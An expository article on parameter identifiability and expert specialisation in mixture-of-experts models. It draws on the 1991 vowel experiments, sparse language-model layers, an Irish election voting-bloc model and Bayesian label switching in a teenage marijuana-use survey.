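# Identifiability and expert specialisation in mixture-of-experts models

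## Gates, experts and identifiable parameters

A mixture-of-experts model is a statistical model or neural network that combines several smaller models, called experts, using a gate that sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. Statisticians use these models to describe populations that contain distinct groups. Engineers use them to build large language models that run only a fraction of their parameters on each piece of text. People in both fields want to say what a particular expert in a fitted model does, for example that it describes the supporters of a certain party or handles computer code. Whether the model supports such a claim depends partly on which of its parameters can be determined from its behaviour, which is an older question in statistics.

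### Local experts and a gate

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced the design in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, as a remedy for interference. A single network that must perform different subtasks on different occasions tends to learn slowly, because a correction for one subtask disturbs weights used for another. With several expert networks and a gate, the correction can stay within the expert that handled the case.

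Whether it does stay there depends on how one measures the error. Earlier systems compared the target with a blend of all the experts' outputs. Each expert then had to cancel whatever error the others left over, and many experts ended up active on every case. Jacobs and colleagues treated the gate as picking a single expert at random, with probabilities that depend on the input, so that the chosen expert has to produce the whole output alone. The resulting model is

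p(y | x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(y | x)

where x is the input, y is the outcome, fᵢ(y | x) is the probability density that expert i assigns to y, and gᵢ(x) is the weight of expert i for that input. In the 1991 model each fᵢ is a bell curve centred on the output of a small network. The weights come from a softmax:

gᵢ(x) = exp(aᵢ + wᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + wⱼ·x)

Each expert has its own constant aᵢ and coefficient vector wᵢ. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one.

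The test problem was to recognise vowels from two resonant frequencies of the voice, measured while 75 speakers said words of the form h–vowel–d, with four vowels roughly as in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had". Each expert was limited to one straight decision boundary in this two-dimensional space. Mixtures of four experts reached the target error after an average of 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of similar size, and both classified 90% of the test cases correctly.

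The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and the experts specialised by pair. In one run with eight experts, expert 5 learned to separate "heed" from "hid". Experts 4 and 6 both helped separate "hod" from "had", where the best boundary is slightly curved and two straight segments fit it better than one. The other five experts had gate weights of practically zero. In every run, with four experts or eight, only two or three remained active.

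### The sparse layer of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer by a vector called the hidden state. In an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture, every hidden state passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks and uses a few of them per token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the computation out as follows, in slightly different symbols. The router (the usual name for the gate here) holds one vector rᵢ for each expert, and the expert's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state h:

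sᵢ = rᵢ·h

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k routing, and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ vᵢ FFNᵢ(h), over the k chosen experts

FFNᵢ is the feed-forward network of expert i. Some designs compute the weights vᵢ by applying a softmax to the scores. Others apply a sigmoid, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and then rescale the results. Suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The layer runs only the experts with scores 2 and 1, and a softmax over all four scores gives them weights of about 0.61 and 0.22.

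The language-model layer resembles the 1991 model less than the shared name suggests. The 1991 formula averages probability densities, each of which is a complete prediction, whereas the language-model layer adds vectors, and later layers transform the sum. This is closer to the blended output that Jacobs and colleagues moved away from because it made the best output for one expert depend on what the others contributed. The chosen experts in a language model depend on each other in the same way, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to do a self-contained job.

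Idle experts were harmless in the vowel task, but in a large model they waste memory and computing power. Developers therefore use load balancing, which keeps the experts about equally busy during training. One method adds a term to the training loss that grows as tokens are divided less evenly among the experts. The other gives each expert a bias, which the training procedure raises when the expert gets too few tokens and lowers when it gets too many. Both methods partly determine each expert's overall share of tokens, so that share is a poor measure of how much of the text needs that expert.

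Many designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. According to Gölge (2026) in *Machine Learns*, Mistral Large 4 has one shared expert, and its router picks 4 of 128 experts for each token.

Every major open-weight frontier model of 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts, according to ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models on 3 December. Ergo uses 8 of 256 routed experts per token plus one shared expert, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

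### What the output determines

A model's parameters are identifiable if the distribution or function that the model produces fixes them uniquely, possibly up to some listed transformations. Two lines are enough to show a failure:

y = a·b·x, with a = 2 and b = 3

y = a·b·x, with a = 1 and b = 6

Both give y = 6x. Data on x and y can determine the product ab, but no quantity of data will determine a.

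In mixtures the same failure can be harder to see. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, consider a population of two groups in which each person makes a fixed number of attempts at something, with a chance of success that depends on the group. The three unknowns are the two chances of success and the first group's share of the population. If everyone makes two attempts, the data consist of the frequencies of 0, 1 and 2 successes. These must sum to one, so they give only two independent equations for the three unknowns.

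Suppose each person makes two attempts at a task, and the population is split equally between people with a success chance of 0.3 and people with a chance of 0.7. The expected frequencies of zero, one and two successes are 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29. A population in which one fifth of the people have a chance of 0.1 and the rest have a chance of 0.6 gives the same frequencies, so even an infinite sample could not favour one description of the population over the other.

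Three attempts per person would be enough to remove the ambiguity. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter illustrated this with a simulation that held the total number of attempts at 500. With 100 people making five attempts each, their Bayesian sampler's draws clustered around the true chances, 0.27 and 0.82. With 250 people making two attempts each, the draws spread over the many parameter values that fit equally well. Adding more people who make two attempts each would not help.

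A reparameterisation is a change of parameters that leaves the output the same for every input. A sparse layer allows several. One can renumber the experts together with their router vectors, which causes the problem statisticians call label switching. One can also add the same vector c to every router vector, which is called a common shift. This changes every score by the same amount, c·h, so the top-k choice and the softmax weights stay the same. Sigmoid weights do change, so in layers that use them the common shift preserves the selection of experts but not the output. Within an expert, one can reorder the hidden units, among other changes. A 1999 theorem gives conditions under which renumbering and the common shift are the only reparameterisations of a statistical mixture of experts, and a later theorem addresses the same question for neural layers.

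A claim about an expert describes the model's behaviour only if it holds for every parameter setting that gives the same output. A claim that fails this test may still be true of the stored numbers, but it describes one particular parameter setting.

Renumbering can give the number 17 to any expert, so "Expert 17 handles punctuation" has no definite meaning unless the numbering is fixed, whereas "Some expert handles punctuation" doesn't depend on the numbering. The values of gate coefficients also depend on a convention. In another simulated example, with 200 observations, two groups and gender as the only input, Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter estimate a gate coefficient of 2.79 for group 2 and conclude that the odds of belonging to group 2 are about 16 times as high for men as for women. The coefficient is 2.79 only because they set group 1's coefficient to zero. Nguyen and Chamroukhi (2017),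 in *An Introduction to the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling*, set the last expert's coefficients to zero, which here would give group 1 a coefficient of −2.79 and group 2 a coefficient of 0. The difference between the groups is 2.79 under either convention, so the conclusion about odds is the same.

Renumbering and shifting are easy to allow for once known, but a case that Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter take from earlier work is harder to handle. Two equally large groups respond to a yes-or-no input, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the input changes from no to yes, the average outcome goes from 2 to 4 in group A and from 1 to −1 in group B. In a rival model, it goes from 2 to −1 in group A and from 1 to 4 in group B. Both models predict outcomes clustered around 2 and 1 for "no", and around 4 and −1 for "yes", in equal proportions. So we cannot tell from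 the data whether the input raises or lowers the average outcome in the group that starts higher, which is probably what a researcher would most like to know. If the input could also take the value 2, the original model would predict averages of 6 and −3 there and the rival −4 and 7, so the data would distinguish the models.

Claims about routing can fail the test too. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token at full weight, and two of its experts are identical. The router could then divide tokens between those two in any way, by topic or at random, without changing the output. A claim about which tokens an expert receives therefore passes the test only if the experts compute different functions.

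### How a role can fail to last

The clearest way for an expert's supposed role to disappear is to change the parameters without changing the model's output on any possible input.

Two parameter settings are nearly equivalent when they produce slightly different distributions, which unlimited data would separate, but fit the available data about equally well. All the systems in the vowel experiment had the same accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues attributed this to the data, in which small changes to the decision boundaries did not affect which examples the systems got wrong. Accuracy on those examples could not have distinguished two mixtures whose experts had slightly different boundaries.

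Retraining from another random seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data) usually produces a model that computes a somewhat different function. A role that vanishes on retraining may have been a real feature of the original model, but we can't assume that other models trained the same way will have it. The vowel runs give a rough idea of what can persist, though the two that Jacobs and colleagues illustrate differ in size as well as in their starting weights. The active experts were 4, 5 and 6 in the run with eight experts, and 0, 1 and 2 in a run with four. In both, a pair of experts shared the boundary between "hod" and "had". Some runs ended with only two active experts, and there a single expert presumably drew that whole boundary. The claim that one expert separates "heed" from "hid" therefore looks like it would hold across runs, while one expert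 drawing half of the other boundary looks more like an accident of some of them.

### Routing and function

The word "specialisation" covers two properties, and an expert can have one without the other. Routing specialisation is the degree to which an expert receives a distinctive set of inputs. Functional specialisation is the degree to which it computes a distinctive function of those inputs.

Experts 0 and 2 in the four-expert vowel run are specialised much more in their routing than in what they compute. The gate favours expert 2 to the left of a line and expert 0 to the right, so each is responsible for its own region. But both separate "hod" from "had", and their boundaries differ only enough to fit a slight curve, so they do nearly the same job. Conversely, a shared expert in a language model receives every token, so it has no routing specialisation, but it may still compute something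 that no other expert in the layer does.

Routing specialisation and functional specialisation also require different evidence. Counting which tokens go to which expert measures routing specialisation but not functional specialisation. Testing for functional specialisation requires comparing what different experts do to the same hidden state, or removing an expert and seeing how the output changes.

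## Voting blocs in the 1997 Irish presidential election

In some statistical applications the experts are meant to be groups of people, so it is fairly clear what would make a description of an expert correct. One example is a study of the 1997 Irish presidential election, in which voters could rank as many or as few of the five candidates as they liked, in order of preference. About a month before the election, Irish Marketing Surveys asked 1,100 people how they would rank the candidates. Seventeen did not intend to vote, leaving 1,083 respondents. In *A Mixture of Experts Model for Rank Data*, Gormley and Murphy (2008) treated the electorate as a mixture of voting blocs, which are groups of voters with similar preferences. Each bloc is an expert, and the gate gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each bloc based on their other survey answers.

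Mary McAleese won with the backing of Fianna Fáil, the main party in government. Fine Gael, the largest opposition party, endorsed Mary Banotti, and Labour endorsed Adi Roche. Derek Nally and Rosemary Scallon ran as independents. Commentators regarded McAleese and Scallon as conservative and the other three as liberal.

### Ranked ballots and four blocs

Within a bloc, each candidate has a support value, and the five values sum to one. A voter fills in the ballot from the top. The chance that a candidate comes first equals that candidate's support. For second place the voter chooses among the remaining four, with their support values rescaled to sum to one, and so on down the ballot. This is the Plackett–Luce model. It gives a ballot that lists candidates a, b and c, in that order, the probability

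P(a, b, c) = p_a × p_b / (1 − p_a) × p_c / (1 − p_a − p_b)

Gormley and Murphy first used Benter's model, a generalisation of Plackett–Luce in which voters may choose their lower preferences less carefully than their first. They estimated the extra parameters at 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 gives Plackett–Luce exactly, so the generalisation made almost no difference. Their later paper, *Clustering ranked preference data using sociodemographic covariates*, used Plackett–Luce itself and estimated the following blocs, with all figures in per cent.

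| Bloc | Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 11 | 28 | 15 | 15 | 31 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 70 | 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 17 | 72 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 53 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 5 |

Bloc 1 leans towards the two conservative candidates, and blocs 2, 3 and 4 favour Roche, McAleese and Banotti respectively.

A ballot that lists McAleese, Banotti and Roche in that order has a probability of 0.72 × 0.17/0.28 × 0.06/0.11, or about 0.24, in bloc 3. The probability is about 0.04 in bloc 4 and between 0.01 and 0.02 in blocs 1 and 2. Weighting these by bloc size gives a probability of about 83% that the voter belongs to bloc 3, the McAleese bloc. Even with a ballot that fits this bloc well, there is about a one-in-six chance that the voter belongs to another.

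Gormley and Murphy had six covariates (recorded facts) for each respondent, including gender, marital status and social class. They compared models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is minus twice the log of the maximised likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better, and with 1,083 respondents each extra parameter adds about 7 points. In the later paper they allowed covariates to enter the gate, the experts, both or neither, and took the best model of each type.

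| Where covariates enter | Best model | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 4 blocs; age and government satisfaction | 8491 |
| Gate and experts | 3 blocs; age and satisfaction in the gate, age in the experts | 8512 |
| Neither | 3 blocs | 8513 |
| Experts only | 1 bloc; government satisfaction | 8528 |

The best model uses age and satisfaction with the government to predict which bloc a person belongs to, and assumes that everyone within a bloc has the same support values. That assumption makes the blocs much easier to describe. If support values varied with age, perhaps only the young members of "the Roche bloc" would favour Roche.

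### Coefficients and the baseline bloc

The gate is a softmax, and Gormley and Murphy wrote it as a set of log odds relative to bloc 1:

log(gₖ / g₁) = βₖ₀ + βₖ₁ × age + βₖ₂ × satisfied + βₖ₃ × not satisfied

Here gₖ is the probability of belonging to bloc k. Age is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and both satisfaction variables are 0 for someone with no opinion. Bloc 1 is the baseline, so its coefficients are all zero.

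The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio. Bloc 4's coefficient for "not satisfied" is 1.25, and exp(1.25) is about 3.5. A dissatisfied voter's odds of being in bloc 4 rather than bloc 1 are therefore about 3.5 times those of a voter of the same age with no opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 11.43. For satisfied voters the ratio is 0.35, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.98. Both ratios make sense, since Banotti was the main opposition party's candidate.

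Age has a much larger effect on bloc 2. Gormley and Murphy report an odds ratio of 0.01 and describe the odds of bloc 2 against bloc 1 as 100 times lower for each unit of age. However, one unit is the whole age range, and the unrounded coefficient of −5.16 implies a factor of about 170. If the respondents' ages spanned 60 years, being ten years older would divide the odds by about 2.4.

The other six of the nine odds ratios have confidence intervals that include 1. Two of these six are the basis for Gormley and Murphy's suggestion that voters interested in politics favoured McAleese, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

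The choice of bloc 1 as the baseline is arbitrary. Subtracting bloc 4's coefficients from every row makes bloc 4 the baseline instead. The table below shows each published coefficient before the arrow and the new one after it.

| Bloc | Constant | Age | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → −0.54 | 0 → −0.44 | 0 → 1.05 | 0 → −1.25 |
| 2 | 0.92 → 0.38 | −5.16 → −5.60 | 0.13 → 1.18 | 1.03 → −0.22 |
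| 3 | −0.46 → −1.00 | −0.05 → −0.49 | 1.14 → 2.19 | 1.33 → 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.54 → 0 | 0.44 → 0 | −1.05 → 0 | 1.25 → 0 |

Changing the baseline changes every coefficient, including the sign of bloc 2's coefficient for "not satisfied", but the difference between any two rows stays the same. Blocs 2 and 3 differ by −0.30 in the last column under either baseline, so the odds ratio between them for dissatisfied voters is always exp(−0.30), or about 0.74.

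This is the common shift from the previous section, applied to the constants as well as the other coefficients. Choosing a baseline selects one of the infinitely many equivalent settings of the coefficients. Renumbering the blocs can change which one is the baseline, and Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter point out that the coefficients then need the same subtraction as well as reordering.

The statement "dissatisfied voters are more likely to be in bloc 2" is therefore meaningful only with a comparison bloc. It is true relative to bloc 1 but false relative to bloc 4, at least for the point estimates. A published table can also omit the comparison a reader would most want. Being satisfied, as against having no opinion, has its largest effect on the odds of bloc 3 against bloc 4, with an odds ratio of exp(2.19), or about 9. This ratio isn't published because neither bloc is the baseline.

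Membership probabilities don't depend on the baseline either, and they can give a different impression from the coefficients. Bloc 3's age coefficient is close to zero, and Gormley and Murphy conclude that age is not a driving covariate for that bloc. Yet among satisfied voters, the fitted probability of belonging to bloc 3 rises from about 31% at the bottom of the age range to about 49% at the top. The odds of bloc 3 relative to bloc 1 hardly change with age, but bloc 2 almost disappears among older voters, and its share goes to the other blocs.

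### Jiang and Tanner's theorem

Renumbering the experts and applying the common shift leave the output unchanged, and other, less obvious reparameterisations might too. Jiang and Tanner (1999), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures-of-Experts*, gave conditions that rule these out. They studied softmax gates combined with experts that are generalised linear models, a family that includes ordinary linear regression and its counterparts for counts and proportions. Under their conditions, if no expert is redundant, the parameters are identifiable once the experts are in a fixed order and one expert's gate coefficients are fixed. They verified the conditions for normal, Poisson, gamma and binomial experts.

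The last condition is needed because the model's output is the same however identical experts divide their combined weight. Fitting more experts than are needed to describe the data creates the same problem.

The argument for the result with normal experts and a single continuous input builds on ordinary mixtures, which have no inputs. Suppose two parameter settings give the same distribution of outcomes at every x.

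For a fixed value of x, each setting is an ordinary mixture of bell curves, and Teicher proved in 1963 that such a mixture determines its components and their weights. Setiawaty's *A Survey on the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* reproduces the proof, which uses transforms of the distributions, but the densities also show the idea. Far enough to the right, the component with the largest variance dominates all the others, and if several share that variance, the one with the largest mean does. Two equal mixtures must therefore agree on this component and its weight. We can subtract it from both and repeat the argument until no components remain.

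So at each x the two settings have the same means, variances and weights, apart from the numbering of the experts. The numbering that matches them may vary with x, but there are finitely many numberings and infinitely many values of x, so at least one numbering works at infinitely many of them. Two straight lines that agree at two points are the same line, so the experts of the two settings are identical under that numbering. Fixing an order for the experts determines which numbering it is.

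The gate coefficients are identifiable by the same argument. The log odds between two experts are a linear function of x, and the two settings agree on them at infinitely many values of x, so the differences between gate coefficients must be the same in both settings. Fixing one expert's coefficients then determines the rest.

Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* for normal experts whose means can be nonlinear functions of several inputs. If two parameter settings give the same distribution, they have the same number of experts and differ at most in how the experts are numbered and in a common shift of the gate parameters. The result requires, among other things, that no two experts have the same parameters and that one set of expert functions cannot match another by using different numberings at different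 inputs.

Jiang and Tanner did not check rankings, so their theorem does not directly cover the election model. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter give a more relevant argument. If covariates enter only the gate, each expert is the same at every x. The experts then cannot be numbered differently at two values of x unless two of them have equal parameters, which the model excludes. The model is therefore identifiable if the corresponding mixture without covariates is identifiable and the covariates vary enough to determine the gate coefficients. The second condition can fail when a covariate perfectly separates one group from the others.

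It is less clear whether a mixture of four Plackett–Luce blocs satisfies the first requirement. Five candidates allow 120 complete rankings, whose frequencies give 119 independent equations for only 19 unknowns (16 support values and 3 shares). Some parameter values still fail the requirement, even with so many more equations than unknowns. If each bloc had its own level of support for Scallon and treated the other four candidates alike, only Scallon's position on a ballot would carry information about the blocs. The five possible positions give four independent frequencies for seven unknowns, so the same ballot frequencies could come from many different sets of blocs.

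The support values for the fitted blocs have standard errors of at most 6 percentage points. If a continuous range of blocs had fitted equally well, some of those errors should have been enormous. Small standard errors can't rule out a separate, quite different set of four blocs that fits equally well, but I doubt that is worth much worry here.

### Two lines and two values of the input

The argument for normal experts relied on x taking infinitely many values. Many covariates in surveys take only two. Suppose x is 0 or 1, and compare two descriptions of a population with two groups:

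Rising and falling: y = x in one group and y = 1 − x in the other

Low and high: y = 0 in one group and y = 1 in the other

If every line has the same amount of random noise around it, both descriptions predict outcomes clustered around 0 and 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1. If the groups are also equally large, the two descriptions give exactly the same data, and we couldn't tell from any sample whether the input affects anyone's outcome. The example in the previous section, with averages of 2 and 1 changing to 4 and −1, has the same structure.

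Grün and Leisch (2007), in *Finite Mixtures of Generalized Linear Regression Models*, use the term intra-component label switching for cases where the labels can be fixed at one value of the input and still switch at another, so that pieces of two groups recombine into new ones. They class it as a generic identifiability problem, meaning one that remains after the numbering is fixed and empty and duplicate components are excluded.

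Grün and Leisch list three changes that would remove the ambiguity in a two-group example of this kind. One is a third value of the input x, which a yes-or-no question cannot have. Another is to observe the same person at both values, which is usually impossible for something like gender. The last is unequal group sizes. If 60% of people are in the rising group at both values of x, then 60% of outcomes cluster around 0 when x = 0 but only 40% do when x = 1, which a low group of constant size could not reproduce.

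Once the gate depends on x, unequal group sizes no longer help with identification. The low group can make up 60% of people at x = 0 and 40% at x = 1, which a logistic gate produces with a constant of 0.41 and a slope of −0.81. A logistic gate with a constant and a slope can take any two values between 0 and 1 at two points, so it can always fit the change in group sizes between them. Putting a covariate in the gate therefore doesn't make this mixture identifiable, though Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter suggest that it might do so for some unidentified regression mixtures.

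In the first description, the input changes people's outcomes but not which group they belong to, while in the second it affects only their group membership. A researcher could report either description with complete confidence in its fit.

Hennig (2000), in *Identifiability of Models for Clusterwise Linear Regression*, found a coverage condition that rules this out. The number of hyperplanes needed to cover all the observed covariate values must be larger than the number of groups. With one covariate, a hyperplane is a single point, so the covariate must take more distinct values than there are groups. Statisticians had previously thought it enough to meet the usual requirement for a single regression, that no covariate is a linear combination of the others, but the two-line example meets that requirement and is still not identifiable.

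The simplest case has one covariate, x, and K groups, each described by a line. Suppose an alternative description contains a line that is not among the original K. At every observed x, this line must meet one of the original lines, but it can meet each of them at most once. It can therefore match them at no more than K values of x, so K + 1 distinct values are enough to rule it out, or three values when there are two groups.

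Categorical covariates make the condition harder to meet than the number of respondents might suggest. Government satisfaction has three levels, which the two satisfaction variables represent as three points in a plane. Two straight lines cover these points, so a regression mixture that used satisfaction in its experts would fail the condition with only two groups. Adding age wouldn't change this, because two planes (one for satisfied respondents and one for everybody else) would still cover all the points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a fitted model that fails it isn't always ambiguous. In this case, two groups could recombine only if age had the same effect in both. Grün and Leisch also say that the condition is computationally hard to check in general, and that models close to an ambiguous one tend to have several solutions that fit almost equally well. They recommend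 refitting the model to data simulated from it to see whether different solutions appear.

### Reading the blocs as groups

The election model avoids the two-line problem because age and satisfaction enter only its gate. The Roche bloc has the same support values for satisfied and dissatisfied voters, so the blocs can't swap support values from one level of satisfaction to another. Keeping covariates out of the experts is an assumption that Gormley and Murphy originally made because the blocs would otherwise be difficult to interpret. The later BIC comparison provides some evidence for it.

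Given that assumption, several statements about the blocs hold however the blocs are numbered and whichever one is the baseline. One bloc gives Roche 70% support, and the odds of a voter belonging to it rather than to the conservative bloc fall steeply with age. Another favours Banotti, and dissatisfied voters are more likely than satisfied ones to belong to it rather than to the conservative bloc. No respondent reported belonging to a bloc, but these statements reasonably describe groups of respondents if "group" means a pattern of preferences that people share with varying probability.

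Such a group may not last. Roche's campaign ran into trouble soon after the poll. Gormley and Murphy compared the blocs they found in that poll with an analysis of an exit poll taken a month later. Blocs favouring McAleese and Banotti appeared in both analyses, but the Roche bloc was missing from the second.

The model's close fit to the first-preference totals is also not evidence for separate blocs, because a single bloc has enough free support values to match any five totals exactly. The four-bloc model predicts that 399 respondents would put McAleese first, compared with the 411 who did, and its predictions for the other four candidates are at least as close. Evidence for separate blocs has to come from the lower preferences and the covariates.

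The number of blocs is the least certain part of the description. The four-bloc model at 8491 and the three-bloc model at 8512 also use covariates differently, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the number of blocs alone. Among models with covariates only in the gate, the 2008 paper gives a BIC of 8490.4 for four blocs, 8498.6 for three blocs with age as the only covariate, and 8512.6 for five blocs (with the signs reversed to match the later paper). If BIC worked as it does in regular models, the gap of about 8 between the first two would favour four blocs by roughly 60 to 1. Gormley and Murphy acknowledge that mixtures don't meet the conditions for that calculation, but they cite theoretical and practical support for using BIC to choose the number of components.

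Other analyses of the same poll found different numbers of blocs. Without covariates, the best Plackett–Luce mixture has three. An earlier model by Gormley and Murphy had two, one of which gave every candidate equal support and collected voters with unusual preferences. Gormley and Murphy attribute the finer division in the model with covariates to information that the ballots lack. This is plausible, but it means that the number of blocs depends partly on what the pollsters asked. Gormley also modelled the poll without blocs, using a continuous space of one or two dimensions, so the mixtures may be dividing voters who differ only gradually into separate groups.

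## Teenagers in a marijuana survey and the label-switching problem

The voting blocs came from a single best fit to the poll, so each bloc kept its number throughout the analysis. A Bayesian analysis produces thousands of plausible parameter settings, and a group numbered 1 in one setting can be numbered 2 in the next. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter describe a model of teenage marijuana use in which this happens.

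### Two groups of teenagers

The data cover 237 teenagers in the National Youth Survey who were 13 years old in 1976. Every year until 1980 they reported how often they had used marijuana in the past year: never, at most once a month, or more often. Each expert in the model is a Markov chain, so the chance of each answer depends on the answer the year before. In the preferred version, these chances can also change from year to year.

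That version has two groups. The table gives each group's estimated share of the teenagers and the chance that a never-user remains one from each survey to the next, both as percentages.

| Group | Share | 1976–77 | 1977–78 | 1978–79 | 1979–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 93 | 89 | 90 | 93 |
| 2 | 44 | 76 | 70 | 75 | 45 |

Multiplying the probabilities along the rows gives a teenager who starts as a never-user about a 69% chance of answering "never" every year in group 1, and about 18% in group 2. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter call group 1 the never-user group and describe group 2 as having a much higher risk of starting. The name for group 1 is slightly inaccurate, since nearly a third of its initial never-users start at some point. On these estimates, someone who answered "never" all five times still has a 17% chance of belonging to group 2.

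They compared models by marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. Its logarithm is −596.5 for the two-group model, −599.4 for the same model with three groups, and −605.5 for the best model with one group. The gap of 9 between the two-group and one-group models favours two groups by about 8,000 to 1.

Adding a gate that depends on sex and on marijuana use in 1976 lowers the figure to −598.5, so the data favour the model without the gate by about 7 to 1. With group 1 as the baseline, the gate coefficient for being male is 0.28 (95% interval −0.71 to 1.22). Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter conclude that boys and girls have about the same risk of belonging to group 2. That seems too strong, because the interval allows the odds for boys to be anywhere from half to more than three times the odds for girls. The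 data are even less informative about use in 1976, whose coefficient has an interval from −1.70 to 1.43, not much narrower than the prior's range of −1.96 to 1.96.

### Why every group gets the same average

The posterior distribution, which describes what is plausible after seeing the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Renumbering the groups, for example by swapping the parameters of groups 1 and 2, does not change the likelihood. The prior is usually exchangeable, meaning that renumbering does not change it either, because the analyst knows nothing in advance that distinguishes one group from another. The posterior is then equally high under every numbering, so with G groups, each mode (peak) belongs to a set of G! equivalent modes.

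Analysts explore the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible parameter settings and visits each region in proportion to its probability. A properly working sampler visits each of the equivalent modes equally often. Here are four invented draws from a two-group model, giving the chance that a never-user remains one for another year.

| Draw | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
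| 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every draw has one group near 0.9 and another near 0.7, but the averages suggest two identical groups at 0.8. Swapping the columns in draws 3 and 4 would give the correct averages of 0.90 and 0.70.

The averages also give the wrong prediction for the population. If the group near 0.9 contains 60% of the teenagers in every draw, the chance that a randomly chosen never-user remains one is about 0.82 in each draw, however the groups are numbered. Putting the averages into the model gives 0.80.

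Label switching also affects the gate. With two groups, a swap reverses the sign of every gate coefficient, so if a sampler visits both modes equally, the draws for the effect of sex average to zero even when the effect is large. An estimate near zero is evidence of a weak effect only if the analyst has first numbered the groups consistently across draws.

Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, show the same thing in measurements of 1,000 crabs that Karl Pearson analysed in 1894. Pearson's colleague Weldon suspected the crabs belonged to two subspecies. Before relabelling, the two groups had the same average and every crab had a probability of about one half of belonging to group 1, even though the draws clearly contained two separate groups.

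### Forcing the labels to switch

A model with two experts has 2 equivalent modes, and one with four has 24. With 64 experts there are about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, so no sampler could visit them all.

Samplers can fail to visit all the modes even when there are only a few. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 observations from four well-separated groups and ran a Gibbs sampler, a common type that updates one subset of the unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. After 150,000 steps, it had found the four group averages but visited only one of the 24 modes. Its output was easy to read because it was stuck in that mode. A sampler that uses flattened versions of the posterior to cross between modes visited 22 of the 24.

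Getting stuck at one of several identical modes does no harm in itself, but a sampler that does so might also miss a mode that describes the data differently. In *Computational and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions*, Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000) therefore built a sampler that could move between well-separated modes.

Random permutation sampling reaches the equivalent modes with less computation. After each step, the sampler renumbers the groups at random. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter used this to calculate the marginal likelihoods, which do not depend on the numbering but are easy to miscalculate if the sampler covers only some of the modes. Their method averages over draws from an approximation to the posterior. If that approximation covered only one of the G! modes, the estimate would be too small by a factor of about G!. On the log scale the error would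 be 0.7 for two groups and 1.8 for three, which would bias the comparison against the larger model. They used 10,000 draws, or about 5,000 per mode with two groups and 1,667 with three. With eight groups there would be more modes than draws.

Forced switching reaches only copies of modes the sampler has already found. Jasra and colleagues consider it appropriate only if the posterior has no genuinely different modes, which an analyst can't know beforehand. Forced switching also removes a useful warning, since labels that never switch on their own suggest that the sampler isn't moving freely.

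### Putting the labels back

The simplest remedy is an ordering constraint. The analyst sorts the groups in every draw by one parameter, such as the mean, so that group 1 always has the lowest value. In the marijuana model, sorting by the chance that a never-user remains one in the last year should work well, because the estimates are 93% and 45%. Sorting by the chance that a heavy user remains one in the first year would order the groups almost at random, because the estimates are 60% and 59%.

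With more groups, there may be no single parameter that separates them all. Jasra and colleagues fitted six groups to the velocities of 82 galaxies, then compared two sets of group means, one from sorting and one from a relabelling algorithm. The figures are in thousands of kilometres per second.

| Group | Sorted by mean | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
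| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Both columns add up to about 127.1, because renumbering moves values between groups without changing them. Sorting assigns the lowest mean in each draw to group 1, whichever group it came from, which lowers the first average and raises the last. Groups 4 and 5 have nearly equal means after relabelling, so their order by mean probably changes often from draw to draw. The sorted average of 8.07 is a good estimate of the lowest of the six means, but a poor estimate of any particular group's mean.

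*An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) reports that Celeux and colleagues tried several ordering constraints on a mixture of three normal distributions and called the results "disturbing". The choice of constraint is supposed to be a convenience, they objected, but it can strongly affect the conclusions. Jasra and colleagues reply that this is to be expected, because a constraint changes the prior by ruling out every setting that violates it, so different constraints amount to different models. This is correct, but it doesn't help an analyst who sorted the groups for convenience and didn't intend to choose a model.

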